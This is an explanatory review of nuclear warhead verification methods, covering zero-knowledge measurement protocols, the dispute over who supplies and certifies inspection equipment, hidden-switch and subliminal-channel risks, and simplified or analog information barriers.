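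Letting the host withhold results protects an honest host well, but it also helps a dishonest one. Marleau and colleagues warned that it takes away some of the value of the inspector's choice. A host whose hoax item was paired with the wrong preload could refuse to release the tubes and blame a fault. The inspector could count every refusal as a failure, but then an honest host would fail whenever a real fault occurred.

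The same problem makes the equipment harder to check. An inspector would like to see it reject a false item, but a rejection reveals the preload. Philippe and colleagues let the inspector pick some used tubes, which the parties recompress to remove the bubbles and then expose to neutrons again to confirm that they respond. A trial with unclassified objects, like the Princeton cubes, could also show a rejection without revealing a weapon secret.

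Repetition takes much longer than in cryptography, where a computer can run thousands of rounds. Each measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that many more than tens of measurements per item would be practical. They also noted that the parties to a treaty usually want to convince other countries as well, but a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because others can't rule out that this person invented the record.

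Their most basic objection concerned the reference item. The protocol shows only that items are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston give the usual answer to the initialisation problem, which is to pick the reference at random from deployed weapons. A template system needs the reference item only once, but Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that this protocol needs the reference warhead itself at every inspection, with an unbroken record of where it has been. Philippe and colleagues reduce the burden slightly by letting the host prepare the preloads from other warheads, so the reference can stay in custody during that step.

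### Two items around one detector

Marleau then worked on a version that needs no preload. His team wanted the inspector to be able to control the detector throughout the measurement, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) describes the result.

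CONFIDANTE compares two items on opposite sides of a neutron detector. A plastic cylinder with a pattern of openings turns around the detector. Wherever one side of the cylinder has an opening, the opposite side has plastic, so whatever part of one item is exposed, the matching part of the other is blocked. If m is 1 when a part of item A is exposed and 0 when it is blocked, the count from that part and its counterpart in item B is roughly:

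count = A × m + B × (1 − m)

When A equals B, m cancels out and the count stays constant as the cylinder turns. The inspector can watch the count live, because a constant count contains no image. When the items differ, the count rises and falls with the pattern.

The team tested the system on two hollow half-spheres of plutonium dioxide at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. With the halves in matching positions, the count over 25 hours was consistent with a constant rate. When they turned one half by 90 degrees, 15 hours of data showed a clear difference. They could also use the mismatched data to make an image showing where one object had more plutonium than the other.

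Marleau and colleagues suggest two ways to limit such a leak. The equipment can run without recording the cylinder's angle, which anyone would need to reconstruct the image. The parties can also check the overall statistic at intervals and stop before an image builds up. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of a newer system that treats any count above or below set limits as a sign that the items differ. The researchers judged the alarm rates high enough to encourage a host to comply.

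CONFIDANTE removes the need to guard preloads, and it may reduce the need to keep one reference warhead available for years. Once an item has matched a trusted warhead, it could serve as the reference for the next comparison, as long as the parties kept track of it. But the method relies on neutrons emitted by the items themselves, so it is poorly suited to uranium. Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2018 that Sandia had not shown that its passive neutron approach could resist a hoax made from a neutron source of similar shape and strength.

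### Replacing the reference with a neural network

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes replacing the reference warhead with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. A source sends neutrons into the item at an energy that splits uranium-235 but has little effect on uranium-238. The neutrons from these fissions pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60 per cent of which the host has filled with plastic rods in a secret pattern. An array of bubble detectors counts the neutrons that get through, and the network classifies the item as genuine or not.

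The host and the inspector would train the network together on simulated measurements, based on what the host has declared. The team's examples included a published warhead model with 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The hoax items included versions with the enrichment reduced to 49 per cent and versions with four kilograms of uranium removed. They report that the network can tell genuine items from hoaxes, but they give no accuracy figure, and the whole study is a simulation.

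The researchers also included loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, and labelled them genuine. They regard the network's acceptance of these pieces as evidence that it does not depend on the secret design, but it also means that a pile of suitable uranium would pass as a warhead. The scheme avoids the initialisation problem mainly by doing the easier job of an attribute system, which is to check whether the container holds enough enriched uranium.

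Its secrecy is also uncertain. The wall scrambles the image, but because the wall is always 60 per cent full, the total count still varies with the amount of uranium-235 in the item. The network relies on this difference, but the inspector, who feeds it the counts, could probably use them to estimate the mass. The inspector would also have to trust software again, and the network's reasoning is hard to check.

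The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) presents the scheme as a breakthrough but reports that the researchers have completed only the first step. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* identifies that step as training the network and lists approval by the Chinese military and acceptance by other countries among the remaining obstacles.

### Where the trust goes

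Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a trade-off between barriers and physical zero-knowledge. A conventional barrier gives a simple answer but may need very complex equipment. Preloaded tubes are simple, but they produce a long list of numbers, which the host can safely show only if every step has gone as planned.

The bubble-detector protocol makes it much easier for the inspector to trust the equipment. No computer handles the secret, the inspector can take spare tubes home to test, and each side can monitor the neutron source with its own instrument. The remaining conditions are mostly physical. The temperature must stay steady, the tubes must respond the same way during preloading and measurement, and the old bubbles must be indistinguishable from the new ones. Inspectors can test these conditions more directly than they can search a processor for hidden functions.

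The host gives up some protection in return. A conventional barrier erases its data if someone opens it, but preloaded tubes leak information if the warhead is misplaced or the neutron beam is weak. The preloads are also as secret as the warhead until the measurement, so the host has to prepare them in private and keep them covered. For methods that use a beam, the host must also certify that the warhead can safely tolerate the radiation. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that their thin test object received about 30 grays in an hour, several times the dose that would usually kill a person.

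Masking foils solve less of the equipment problem because they still need electronic detectors. The inspector can examine these detectors more freely, though, since the signal is masked before it reaches them. The host has to trust that the foil hides enough, and the inspector has to trust that the foil stays the same. None of the methods that compare items reduces the need for a genuine reference, and the bubble-detector protocol increases it by requiring the reference warhead at every inspection.

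The published experiments used metal cubes, uranium plates, stand-in metals and plutonium dioxide shells, none of which had a secret design. Vavrek and colleagues conclude that nuclear weapons laboratories will have to assess whether any such method is useful and secure, because universities cannot test it on weapons materials in classified shapes.

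## Why can the host and the inspector not both trust the same equipment?

Almost every way of checking a warhead depends on a machine that one party builds or handles and the other has to trust. Either party could get the assurance it needs by building the machine, testing it and guarding it until the measurement, but they can't both do that with the same machine. The Los Alamos paper *Information barriers and authentication* (2001) traces this difficulty to the definition of a useful barrier, which has to satisfy both parties.

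### The recorder and the switch

The host fears that the equipment hides a recorder, which would store the measurement until the inspector took the machine home, or a transmitter, which would send it out immediately. To prevent transmission, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, want the design to block radio, infrared, ultraviolet and sound. In the slides for their talk, they add that the host also has to protect information the equipment might pick up about the host's buildings and procedures.

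Even a tiny leak could matter. TRIS, the American template system, reduces a warhead's gamma spectrum to 17 counts. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the counts would fill 68 bytes, about one line of print.

The inspector fears a hidden override that makes the machine show a pass when it should show a fail. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call this a "hidden switch". They explain that measuring known sources can reveal a broken or badly designed machine, but not a feature that operates only when triggered. The trigger could be a date, a radio signal or a mark on the container. Russia's AVNG recognized unclassified test sources by grooves in their containers, the kind of cue a hidden switch could use.

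A clever override would hide small discrepancies and still let the equipment reject large ones. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote one for a gamma detector in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. When the host expects an inspection, it duplicates a random ten per cent of the recorded gamma rays. The host could then present a weapon with a tenth of its gamma-emitting material missing. If the radiation fell in proportion, the duplicates would bring the count to 0.9 × 1.1, or 99 per cent of the correct value. After ten such weapons, the host would have kept one weapon's worth of that material.

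The override replaces functions in a shared software library and leaves the measuring program unchanged, so an inspector who checked only that program would find nothing wrong.

### The last private look

If the inspector builds the machine and brings it to the host's site, the host will want to take it apart before letting it near a warhead. The host will want to do this in private, because an inspector who watched would learn what the host can and cannot detect. For this reason, MacArthur and colleagues write in their slides that they expect the parties to share the points of access to the machine but not their methods of checking it.

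When the host searches the machine for a recorder, it could also install a switch. Vavrek and colleagues call certification a prime opportunity for tampering, especially if the inspector is absent. The inspector would therefore want to examine the machine again afterwards, in private. But the inspector could then add a recorder, so the host would have to repeat its search. Whichever party examined the machine last would be satisfied, but the other would have a reason to examine it again.

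If the host builds the machine, the inspector wants to take it home for a while and test it. When the machine comes back from the inspector's laboratory, the host has almost the same worry as if the inspector had built it.

Buying a standard instrument from a neutral manufacturer does not ensure that both sides can trust it either. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that trust depends on who last had sole control of the equipment. If the host buys a commercial detector and has it ready when the inspector arrives, the inspector has to treat it as the host's equipment.

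The inspector could instead examine the machine for signs of tampering after the measurement, but by then it has processed secret data. Although designers want the machine to hold nothing sensitive once the power is off, the host has to be sure that no chip keeps a trace that a well-equipped foreign laboratory could read. The British and Norwegian designers let inspectors examine every module afterwards except the one that had processed the data.

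If the host refuses to release the machine, the inspector can't tell whether the host has an honest fear of a leak or is hiding tampering. A delay could also give the host time to undo any tampering, so Vavrek and colleagues warn that the host must return the equipment in a way that prevents this, for example immediately after the measurement.

### A sealed box with a secret key

MacArthur and colleagues hold that neither party should accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part of the system that it does not fully understand. Their slides also exclude secret keys on both sides. These rules exclude a small sealed module that the host never opens and that signs each result with a secret key, so that the host could not forge one. An inspector who cannot be the last to examine the whole machine might otherwise settle for such a module.

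Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, found a strong reason for the host to refuse. He studied devices that one country places on another's territory to monitor a treaty and that send their readings home. The inspector has to know that the host did not forge a reading, and the host has to know that the message contains only the reading.

If the device uses a single key to encrypt and decrypt, the host cannot have the key in advance, because it could then forge messages. The inspector can hand over the key after each message, but by then the inspector already has any secret the message contained. Using two keys seemed to solve this. The device encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds another key that can only decrypt. The host can then read every message before sending it on but cannot forge one.

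*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows that the host can read the whole message and still miss information hidden in it. Suppose the inspector has secretly chosen a cipher with two encryption keys. Each key turns the message "pass" into a different coded text, but the host's key turns both texts back into "pass", so the host sees exactly the message it agreed to. The device uses one encryption key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The inspector learns the hidden bit by encrypting "pass" with each key and checking which result matches the text the device sent.

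In this scheme the inspector gives up some protection against forgery. Simmons gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros that show it is genuine. A forger picking a coded text at random would have a one in 65,536 chance of finding an acceptable one. Hiding one bit by allowing two acceptable texts for each message doubles that chance to one in 32,768, and each further hidden bit doubles it again.

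Digital signatures avoid even this cost. In a scheme by the cryptographer ElGamal, the signer has a secret number u and normally picks a new random number r for each message m. The signer calculates x from r, then finds a y that satisfies:

m = u × x + r × y (mod p − 1)

Here p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means keeping only the remainder after division by p − 1. The signature consists of x and y. A dishonest device can use a hidden message as r, and anyone who knows u can recover the message.

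For example, let p be 23, u be 3 and the hidden message be 7. To sign the open message 10, the device could send x = 17 and y = 13, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 is 142, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 22. The host sees a valid signature on 10, while the inspector can use u to recover the 7. Real systems use numbers too large for the host to find u by trial and error.

In schemes like this, Simmons found that the hidden channel can carry as much as the open one. The 17 counts in a TRIS spectrum take up 544 bits. If each signature hid 100 bits, six signed results could carry the whole spectrum.

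ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells Simmons's account of how he came across the problem while working on verification of the SALT II treaty of 1979. The United States planned to shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could count the missiles without being able to target them. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was present. A Soviet-built cryptographic module inside would then produce a checksum for the unit's answer.

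After experts had approved the design, Simmons saw that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the checksum. Ten bits would have been enough to number each of the 1,000 silos. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the system, thought his method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States dropped the scheme because of its cost.

Some of this history is doubtful. Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later and could no longer understand some of his own notes. One reader of the blog also disputes that SALT II limited Minuteman missiles in this way. The mathematics does not depend on the history. In 1985 Simmons traced the idea to treaty verification and mentioned a ban on nuclear tests.

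The agency had a point about prevention. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed a system that provably leaves no room for a hidden message and suggested using it for treaties, so the host need not object to every signature. But the proof applies to a module only if the module runs that system, and the host cannot confirm this without opening it. An inspector has the same objection to a sealed chip supplied by the host, because the chip could contain a hidden switch.

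### Who brings the equipment

According to MacArthur and colleagues, inspectors usually design and build the equipment for ordinary IAEA inspections, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. American work on warheads has mostly assumed that the host will supply the equipment instead. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) reports that a US government task force considered a "host supply" scenario meant to give classified information "paramount protection". Kouzes and Fuller thought the host would most likely supply the equipment for sensitive items and also operate it while the inspector watched. The hosts also supplied the equipment in the British-Norwegian exercises.

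Kouzes and Fuller's laboratory was then leading the work on authenticating equipment for the Russian plutonium store at Mayak, where the United States would have been the inspector. So American experts expected the host to supply the equipment even when that put their own country in the weaker position. They may have been thinking ahead to Russian inspections of American sites.

The host's case is even stronger for digital equipment. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk in Beijing, Marleau (2015) said the host would want to own any such device and vet it thoroughly, because malicious code is so hard to find. He also asked how the inspector could gain confidence that the code does what it should.

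The American demonstration of 2000 showed the drawback for the inspector, as the Russian visitors could examine the machine only after the measurements. MacArthur and colleagues class that system as host-driven and say the inspector's opportunity to authenticate such equipment is "often very constrained".

New START provided for neutron detectors that the host could use to show that an object it had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspectors supplied the detectors unless both countries agreed in the treaty's joint commission that the host could supply them. Whichever party supplied the detectors, the other had a chance to examine them.

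| Stage | If the inspectors supplied the detectors | If the host supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Host received one of each model to buy or examine | Inspectors received one of each model, with documentation |
| Reply | Host answered within 30 days | Inspectors answered within 30 days |
| On arrival at the point of entry | Host could partly dismantle the sets within eight hours, with inspectors present | Inspectors could partly dismantle the sets within an agreed time, with the host present |
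| Storage between inspections | In the inspectors' tamper-proof containers | In the host's tamper-proof containers, under the inspectors' seals |
| If all the containers showed tampering | Inspectors could use another set they had brought | Inspectors could re-examine the sets, for a delay of up to 12 hours |

When the inspectors supplied the equipment, the host could search the sample privately for 30 days, as it wanted, but nobody would use that sample in an inspection. The host had eight hours to examine the sets that the inspectors might use, and could open those only in the inspectors' presence.

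This was a sensible way to divide private access. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had adopted a similar rule under the earlier START treaty, requiring inspectors to hand over a sample of each model.

The inspectors still had to leave their detectors in a locked room on the host's territory between visits. Both parties had to be present to open the containers in the room, so the inspectors relied on locks and seals. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with the resources of a state could defeat most of these without leaving evidence.

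At the next visit the inspectors had up to four hours to choose a set and test it. Using their own detectors, they took two background readings, which had to agree to within 30 per cent of their average, and then measured a calibration source. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 per cent of the value marked on it. These tests would reveal a dead or drifting detector, but not a switch. Vavrek and colleagues also note that the procedure included little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

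Both governments could accept these limits because the measurement revealed so little. A neutron counter held next to a non-nuclear object records roughly the background, which is no secret. The New START annex even required inspectors to take their detectors home if they broke down. A host would hardly agree to let them take home a machine that had recorded a warhead's gamma spectrum. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree on who supplies equipment and who may open it, but they did not have to decide what happens to a machine that has recorded secret data.

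### Can both sides check the machine at once?

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron make the most direct argument that certification and authentication are compatible. They begin with an apparent imbalance between the host, who demands total confidence that the machine will not leak, and the inspector, who asks only for "appropriate" confidence that its results are accurate. The word "appropriate" comes from the US task force's 2001 definition of authentication.

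The two standards differ for practical reasons. A host cannot take back a leaked secret. If each measurement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the design, the chance of at least one leak in 500 measurements would be 39 per cent. An inspector may be able to accept a lower chance of success at each inspection. If each of five inspections had an even chance of finding a hidden switch, the chance of missing it all five times would be 1 in 32. This assumes that the searches are independent, though, and a switch hidden well enough to escape one search will probably escape the next.

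Neither party can have total confidence in the equipment. Kouzes and colleagues point out that the inspector's confidence can approach 100 per cent but never reach it, however much time and money goes into authentication. The same limit probably applies to certification. In practice, "total" confidence probably means that the host's security officials know of no way for the secret to escape and will stop the inspection if they think of one.

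MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why the imbalance is smaller than it looks. Most arms control treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position should expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. Either party can also veto the design, so a machine that does not satisfy the inspector will never be used.

Reciprocity works reasonably well between two nuclear powers that inspect each other. It does not help an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons or from the IAEA, who will never be a host. It also deters cheating only if the host thinks the other side might find out or is likely to retaliate on suspicion.

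The veto provides bargaining power while the parties are designing the machine. Once they have approved the design, the inspector has to worry about changes to individual copies, which the veto does not prevent. A host that would rather avoid verification might also welcome the deadlock a veto could cause.

The argument that the host's and the inspector's needs are compatible is convincing as far as design goes. The Los Alamos team lists 14 principles for a trustworthy machine, such as simplicity, separate modules and complete documentation, and none of them conflicts with either side's needs. Ten serve both parties. Two concern only the host, which needs the machine to reveal nothing when it fails and to hold nothing sensitive when it is off. The other two, protection against unauthorized access and a way to detect tampering, matter mostly to the inspector, since the host already controls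 the building.

The disagreement over possession is harder to remove by good design. One of the team's slides asks "Who gets it last?" and answers that the parties can't both have it last. The team proposes this sequence:

1. The parties design the machine together.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home.
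4. The inspector examines the second copy in a laboratory of its own.
5. The parties test the chosen machine together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the declared item.

The host never has to certify a machine that has been in the inspector's laboratory, and the inspector can dismantle a copy that the host could not choose. To that extent, the team is right that one party's checks need not undo the other's.

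But the host is still the last to examine the machine that measures the warhead in private, as Kouzes and Fuller acknowledge in their own account of random selection. The inspector examines a different copy and has to infer that the two are the same, which is reasonable only if nobody alters the chosen machine between selection and measurement. MacArthur and colleagues' procedure therefore avoids much of the problem of examining a machine, but it requires the inspector to guard the chosen one inside the host's facility, which they themselves call "extremely difficult".

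The joint test in step five is also weaker than it sounds. A realistic test needs kilograms of the host's plutonium or uranium, in a building the host controls. The team finds it hard to see how anyone could put a test source into the machine without the host knowing which source it is. A host that knew could leave its switch off until the real measurement. In 2012, the team knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host might allow.

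The argument also assumes that both parties are "officially and unofficially" committed to the treaty. The team leaves out cases where one of them is not, which is a large omission because the inspector needs protection from a hidden switch mainly when the host intends to cheat. The procedure would probably prevent much needless suspicion between two committed governments, but it would give less assurance against a government that had signed the treaty while planning to keep some of its warheads.

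### Open or manageable?

Specialists still disagree about how serious the problem is. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) write that researchers have worked on it for 30 years and that programmable parts make it harder. But they think they may have found a "major breakthrough", a way for one party to trust a module that the other supplies. Tolk had worked on these questions since before the US government set up its working group on information barriers in 1999.

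Brotz, at the same laboratory as Simmons, is more cautious. An inspector can check simple hardware by looking at it or X-raying it, but has to check software and programmable chips in other ways. At each stage of development, from written requirements to finished circuit board, someone has to show that the product does everything the parties agreed to and nothing more. Brotz reports that many of the tools for these checks are still being researched or do not exist, and that even a successful check is likely to leave some doubt.

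Vavrek and colleagues, writing six years after Benz and Tolk, are blunter. They mention several field trials, including the Data Authentication Demonstration of 2022, and conclude that authentication "remains an open problem" in arms control. They had some reason to stress the need for a new method because they were proposing one. But nobody has yet shown that a rival government would accept any of the proposed solutions for a measurement on a real warhead.

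Avoiding digital computers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Marleau pointed out in Beijing that in the bubble-detector protocol, the host owns the preloaded pattern, the measurement and the result. The inspector still has to establish that a relevant measurement took place.

New kinds of inspection may also leave equipment in the host's hands for longer. The Norwegian radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024) describes a Quad exercise at Sandia where participants studied continuous monitoring of nuclear facilities, which could show whether a state was secretly making or maintaining weapons between inspections. The monitoring equipment has to stay on the host's site after the inspectors leave.

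The optimists and pessimists are partly answering different questions. Kouzes and colleagues treat the required level of confidence as a policy decision, and add that authentication costs rise ever more steeply as that level goes up. A government might accept some doubt about the machine if its inspectors had other evidence, but much less if the machine were its main safeguard.

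## Which methods narrow the dispute over the equipment, and by how much?

An inspector gains little from a machine that might not work as agreed. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) made this point in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* while advising on equipment for the Russian plutonium store at Mayak. They wrote that if the inspector cannot establish that the measuring system is credible, it would be much cheaper just to trust the host's word about the containers.

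They recommended complete openness about hardware and software, along with random selection and private testing of duplicates. Engineers have since proposed more specific methods. Some let one party take apart copies that will never measure a warhead, and others leave fewer or simpler parts to check.

### Choosing at random among copies

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron wanted the host to certify several copies of the equipment and the inspector to pick among them. Engel and Danagoulian reverse the roles for their neutron system. The inspector supplies n copies, the host takes apart n − 2 of them, and the parties use the other two interchangeably. The host never needs to open a machine that will measure a warhead, so it loses its best opportunity to install a hidden switch.

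Suppose the inspector has hidden recorders in two of the copies. There are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs that the host could leave unopened, and only one of them consists of the two doctored copies. If the host chooses at random, the chance that both recorders escape is:

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, the formula gives 1 in 45. Kowitt and colleagues use the same formula for their own detector and treat it as a limit on the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected.

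If one recorder is enough, however, the risk is much higher. A single doctored copy among n has a 2 ÷ n chance of being one of the two that the host leaves unopened, or 1 in 5 with ten copies. The inspector would have to supply 90 copies to reduce this to 1 in 45. The recorder would also have to leave the readings unchanged, since the host might notice if the two machines disagreed. If the host opened nine copies and used only the tenth, the risk would fall to 1 in 10, but there would be no spare.

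In Engel and Danagoulian's system, a recorder would do less harm because a masking foil alters the signal before it reaches the detector. They regard equipment checks as extra assurance. A conventional barrier has no such protection, so a recorder inside it could store the whole spectrum.

Both figures assume that the host's examination always finds tampering. If it can miss some, the inspector can risk doctoring more copies. Suppose the host overlooks a recorder four times out of five. The inspector would then do best to doctor four of the ten copies, which gives a 36 per cent chance that at least one goes into use and the host finds none of the others. If the host could never find a recorder, the inspector could doctor all ten.

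### What an examination can find

The processor is usually the hardest part to examine. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, expect it to be the most complex component of most treaty equipment. Kowitt and colleagues explain that a digital chip may contain millions of transistors with features about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They say current techniques cannot confirm that such a chip contains no undeclared circuits. A laboratory can grind a chip away and photograph it layer by layer, but this destroys the chip, so the laboratory has to assume that the one in the measuring machine is identical.

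*BRACE*, a paper from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, reports that makers of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) commonly leave undisclosed functions in them, for example to test the chips, save money or hide known faults. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the buyer configures by loading a file. An attacker could exploit the undisclosed functions, but existing checking tools look for malicious circuits only in the buyer's configuration file.

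Random selection does not help if every chip from a factory contains the same undisclosed function, because an examiner who compares ten copies will find no difference between them.

### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Sandia National Laboratories' *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017) points out that the party supplying the equipment starts with more confidence in it, and that the other party must gain similar confidence before using it. Another Sandia project tries to give each party that greater initial confidence in part of the machine.

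TRIS, the American template system, has a red side that handles the secret measurement and a black side that handles the display. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) keep this division but have the host provide the red-side hardware and the inspector provide its firmware, the program built into the device. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result.

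The host can then be sure that no foreign circuit touches the measurement, which rules out a transmitter or memory chip hidden by the inspector. The inspector knows what the program is supposed to do and reads the answer on its own equipment, so the host cannot rig the final display.

Each party still has to check the other's contribution. The inspector's firmware might leak information through the permitted result, for example by sending it slightly earlier or later. The host can prevent this by designing the hardware to release every result at a fixed time. The inspector's task is harder. The host's chip might alter the answer after the firmware calculates it, and the firmware cannot reliably check the chip because the chip controls what the firmware can observe.

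The project uses an FPGA for the red side. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, an earlier paper by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, argues that an FPGA is flexible enough for the job and has fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor. The parties could also use the same hardware with different sensors, so they would not have to develop new checks for every instrument. But an FPGA is the kind of chip in which makers leave undisclosed functions, and because it is reprogrammable, both parties have to make sure that nobody changes the configuration after they approve it.

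Brotz and colleagues describe the arrangement as a design concept, and the case for it still rests mostly on reasoning. It should reduce the inspector's doubts about software and the host's doubts about hardware, but it does much less to reassure an inspector who thinks the host has tampered with the chip.

### Old processors

Princeton researchers began by making a barrier that anyone could study. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2018), in *Information barrier experimental*, observed that research groups typically did not publish their designs in detail, which made them hard for others to trust. Their device, the IBX, uses a commercial board called the Red Pitaya. The board's maker, Red Pitaya (2021), reports in *Nuclear warhead verification* that the IBX's parts cost about $700 and that the device detected small differences between spectra in tests with kilograms of nuclear material in Nevada.

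The IBX was open but fairly complicated. According to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), it runs a version of the Linux operating system and does most of its analysis in Python. Geelhood and colleagues had warned that operating systems are generally impossible to authenticate. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) acknowledge that the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary. They also criticise most earlier projects for praising simplicity without achieving it.

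| System | Main processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| American six-attribute system | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| Second version of TRIS | AMD 586 and an FPGA | 133 MHz | DOS |
| British-Norwegian barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

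Kütt and Glaser built the IBX II around an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current one. They added one card to power a sodium iodide detector and another to turn its pulses into numbers. The software sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 256 channels, merges the channels into 12 broad energy groups and compares the groups with a template.

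They tested it with weak laboratory sources, using cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 as the false one. They measured each 150 times, and the results for the two were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The spectra from the old processor were essentially as good as those from a modern instrument. The device has not been shown to distinguish a warhead from a carefully made hoax item.

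Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has very little capacity for hidden functions, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned a way to defeat an information barrier that did not yet exist.

The argument about capacity is weak because a switch that turns a fail into a pass needs only a few instructions, and twelve stored counts would fit in less than 50 bytes. The argument about age is much stronger, but only if the chip really is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a cheating host could commission a doctored version and put it in an old-looking package.

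The 6502 has one important advantage over a modern chip because an examiner knows what it should look like. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, reconstructed the complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest using a high-resolution X-ray microscope to compare chips with this known circuit, or finding a way to confirm the chips' age, but leave both to future work. The examiner would also have to check the computer's other chips and the two added cards, one of which contains a modern power supply.

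### Short programs and mathematical proof

Simple hardware also forces programmers to keep the software short. The IBX II program is about 4,000 bytes long and needs less than 1,500 bytes of extra memory. Kütt and Glaser wrote it in assembly code, one of the two options that Norway and the United Kingdom had compared.

Even short, readable code can hide a trick. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, was about a hypothetical information barrier. Vavrek and colleagues say the inspector should have access to the source code, the compiler and the finished program, but they consider checking them necessary but not sufficient.

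A mathematical proof can give stronger assurance about a calculation. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia prototype that measures a mock warhead and records the data in encrypted form. Inspectors can analyse the encrypted data anywhere, at any time, without seeing the original measurement. Cryptographic proofs support the method's security, and it needs no custom hardware to keep the data inside a box.

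This solves much of the problem of possession, because the inspector does the analysis on its own computer. But a proof about encrypted data cannot show that the data came from the declared item. The parties still have to trust the detector and the device that encrypts its readings, because a dishonest host could feed false numbers into a correct calculation. And because the inspector may keep a copy of the encrypted data, the host has to trust the encryption for as long as the warhead design must stay secret, which could be many decades.

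### A barrier with no digital parts

Kowitt and colleagues built their barrier without a processor or software. It consists of about 500 separate electrical parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, which an examiner can X-ray, test individually or cut open. The parts are common enough that either party could buy its own for comparison.

The equipment sends short pulses of neutrons through the item and, like Engel and Danagoulian's system, distinguishes the neutrons' energies by their travel times. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage indicates how much time has passed. One circuit opens a gate when the voltage reaches a set level, and another closes it at a higher level. While the gate is closed, the detector's signals go to ground and never reach the counter.

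Further circuits select and count signals of the height that neutrons produce. A row of lights shows the total in binary, and the operator times the measurement with a stopwatch. The parties use a digital oscilloscope to set the gate, then disconnect the oscilloscope before the measurement.

To test the barrier, the researchers used a thin foil of uranium enriched to 91.7 per cent as the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium as the hoax item. They counted neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse, when uranium-235 absorbs many of them. They then counted those arriving between 95 and 105 microseconds, when neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has an absorption peak, and divided the first rate by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium. Allowing for the uncertainty in each, the difference was:

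(0.482 − 0.372) ÷ √(0.0081² + 0.016²) ≈ 6 standard deviations

A modern digital instrument gave similar ratios, 0.362 and 0.489, which is good evidence that the circuit worked as designed. But the test was fairly easy because the genuine and hoax items were at opposite extremes of enrichment. With the same uncertainties, a hoax whose ratio was halfway between theirs would differ from the genuine item by only about three standard deviations.

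The result also excludes one of the three days of measurements because the neutron source was unstable. On that day, the researchers used a digital instrument to correct for changes in the source's output. The corrected ratios were 0.382 and 0.465, about 3.6 standard deviations apart. They plan to make this correction with analog parts, which would remove the need for the digital instrument but add to the circuit.

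The inspector sees the counts from both time windows and applies an agreed statistical test. The circuit itself does not give a pass or a fail. The gate limits how much the inspector can see, and a masking foil protects the information that remains.

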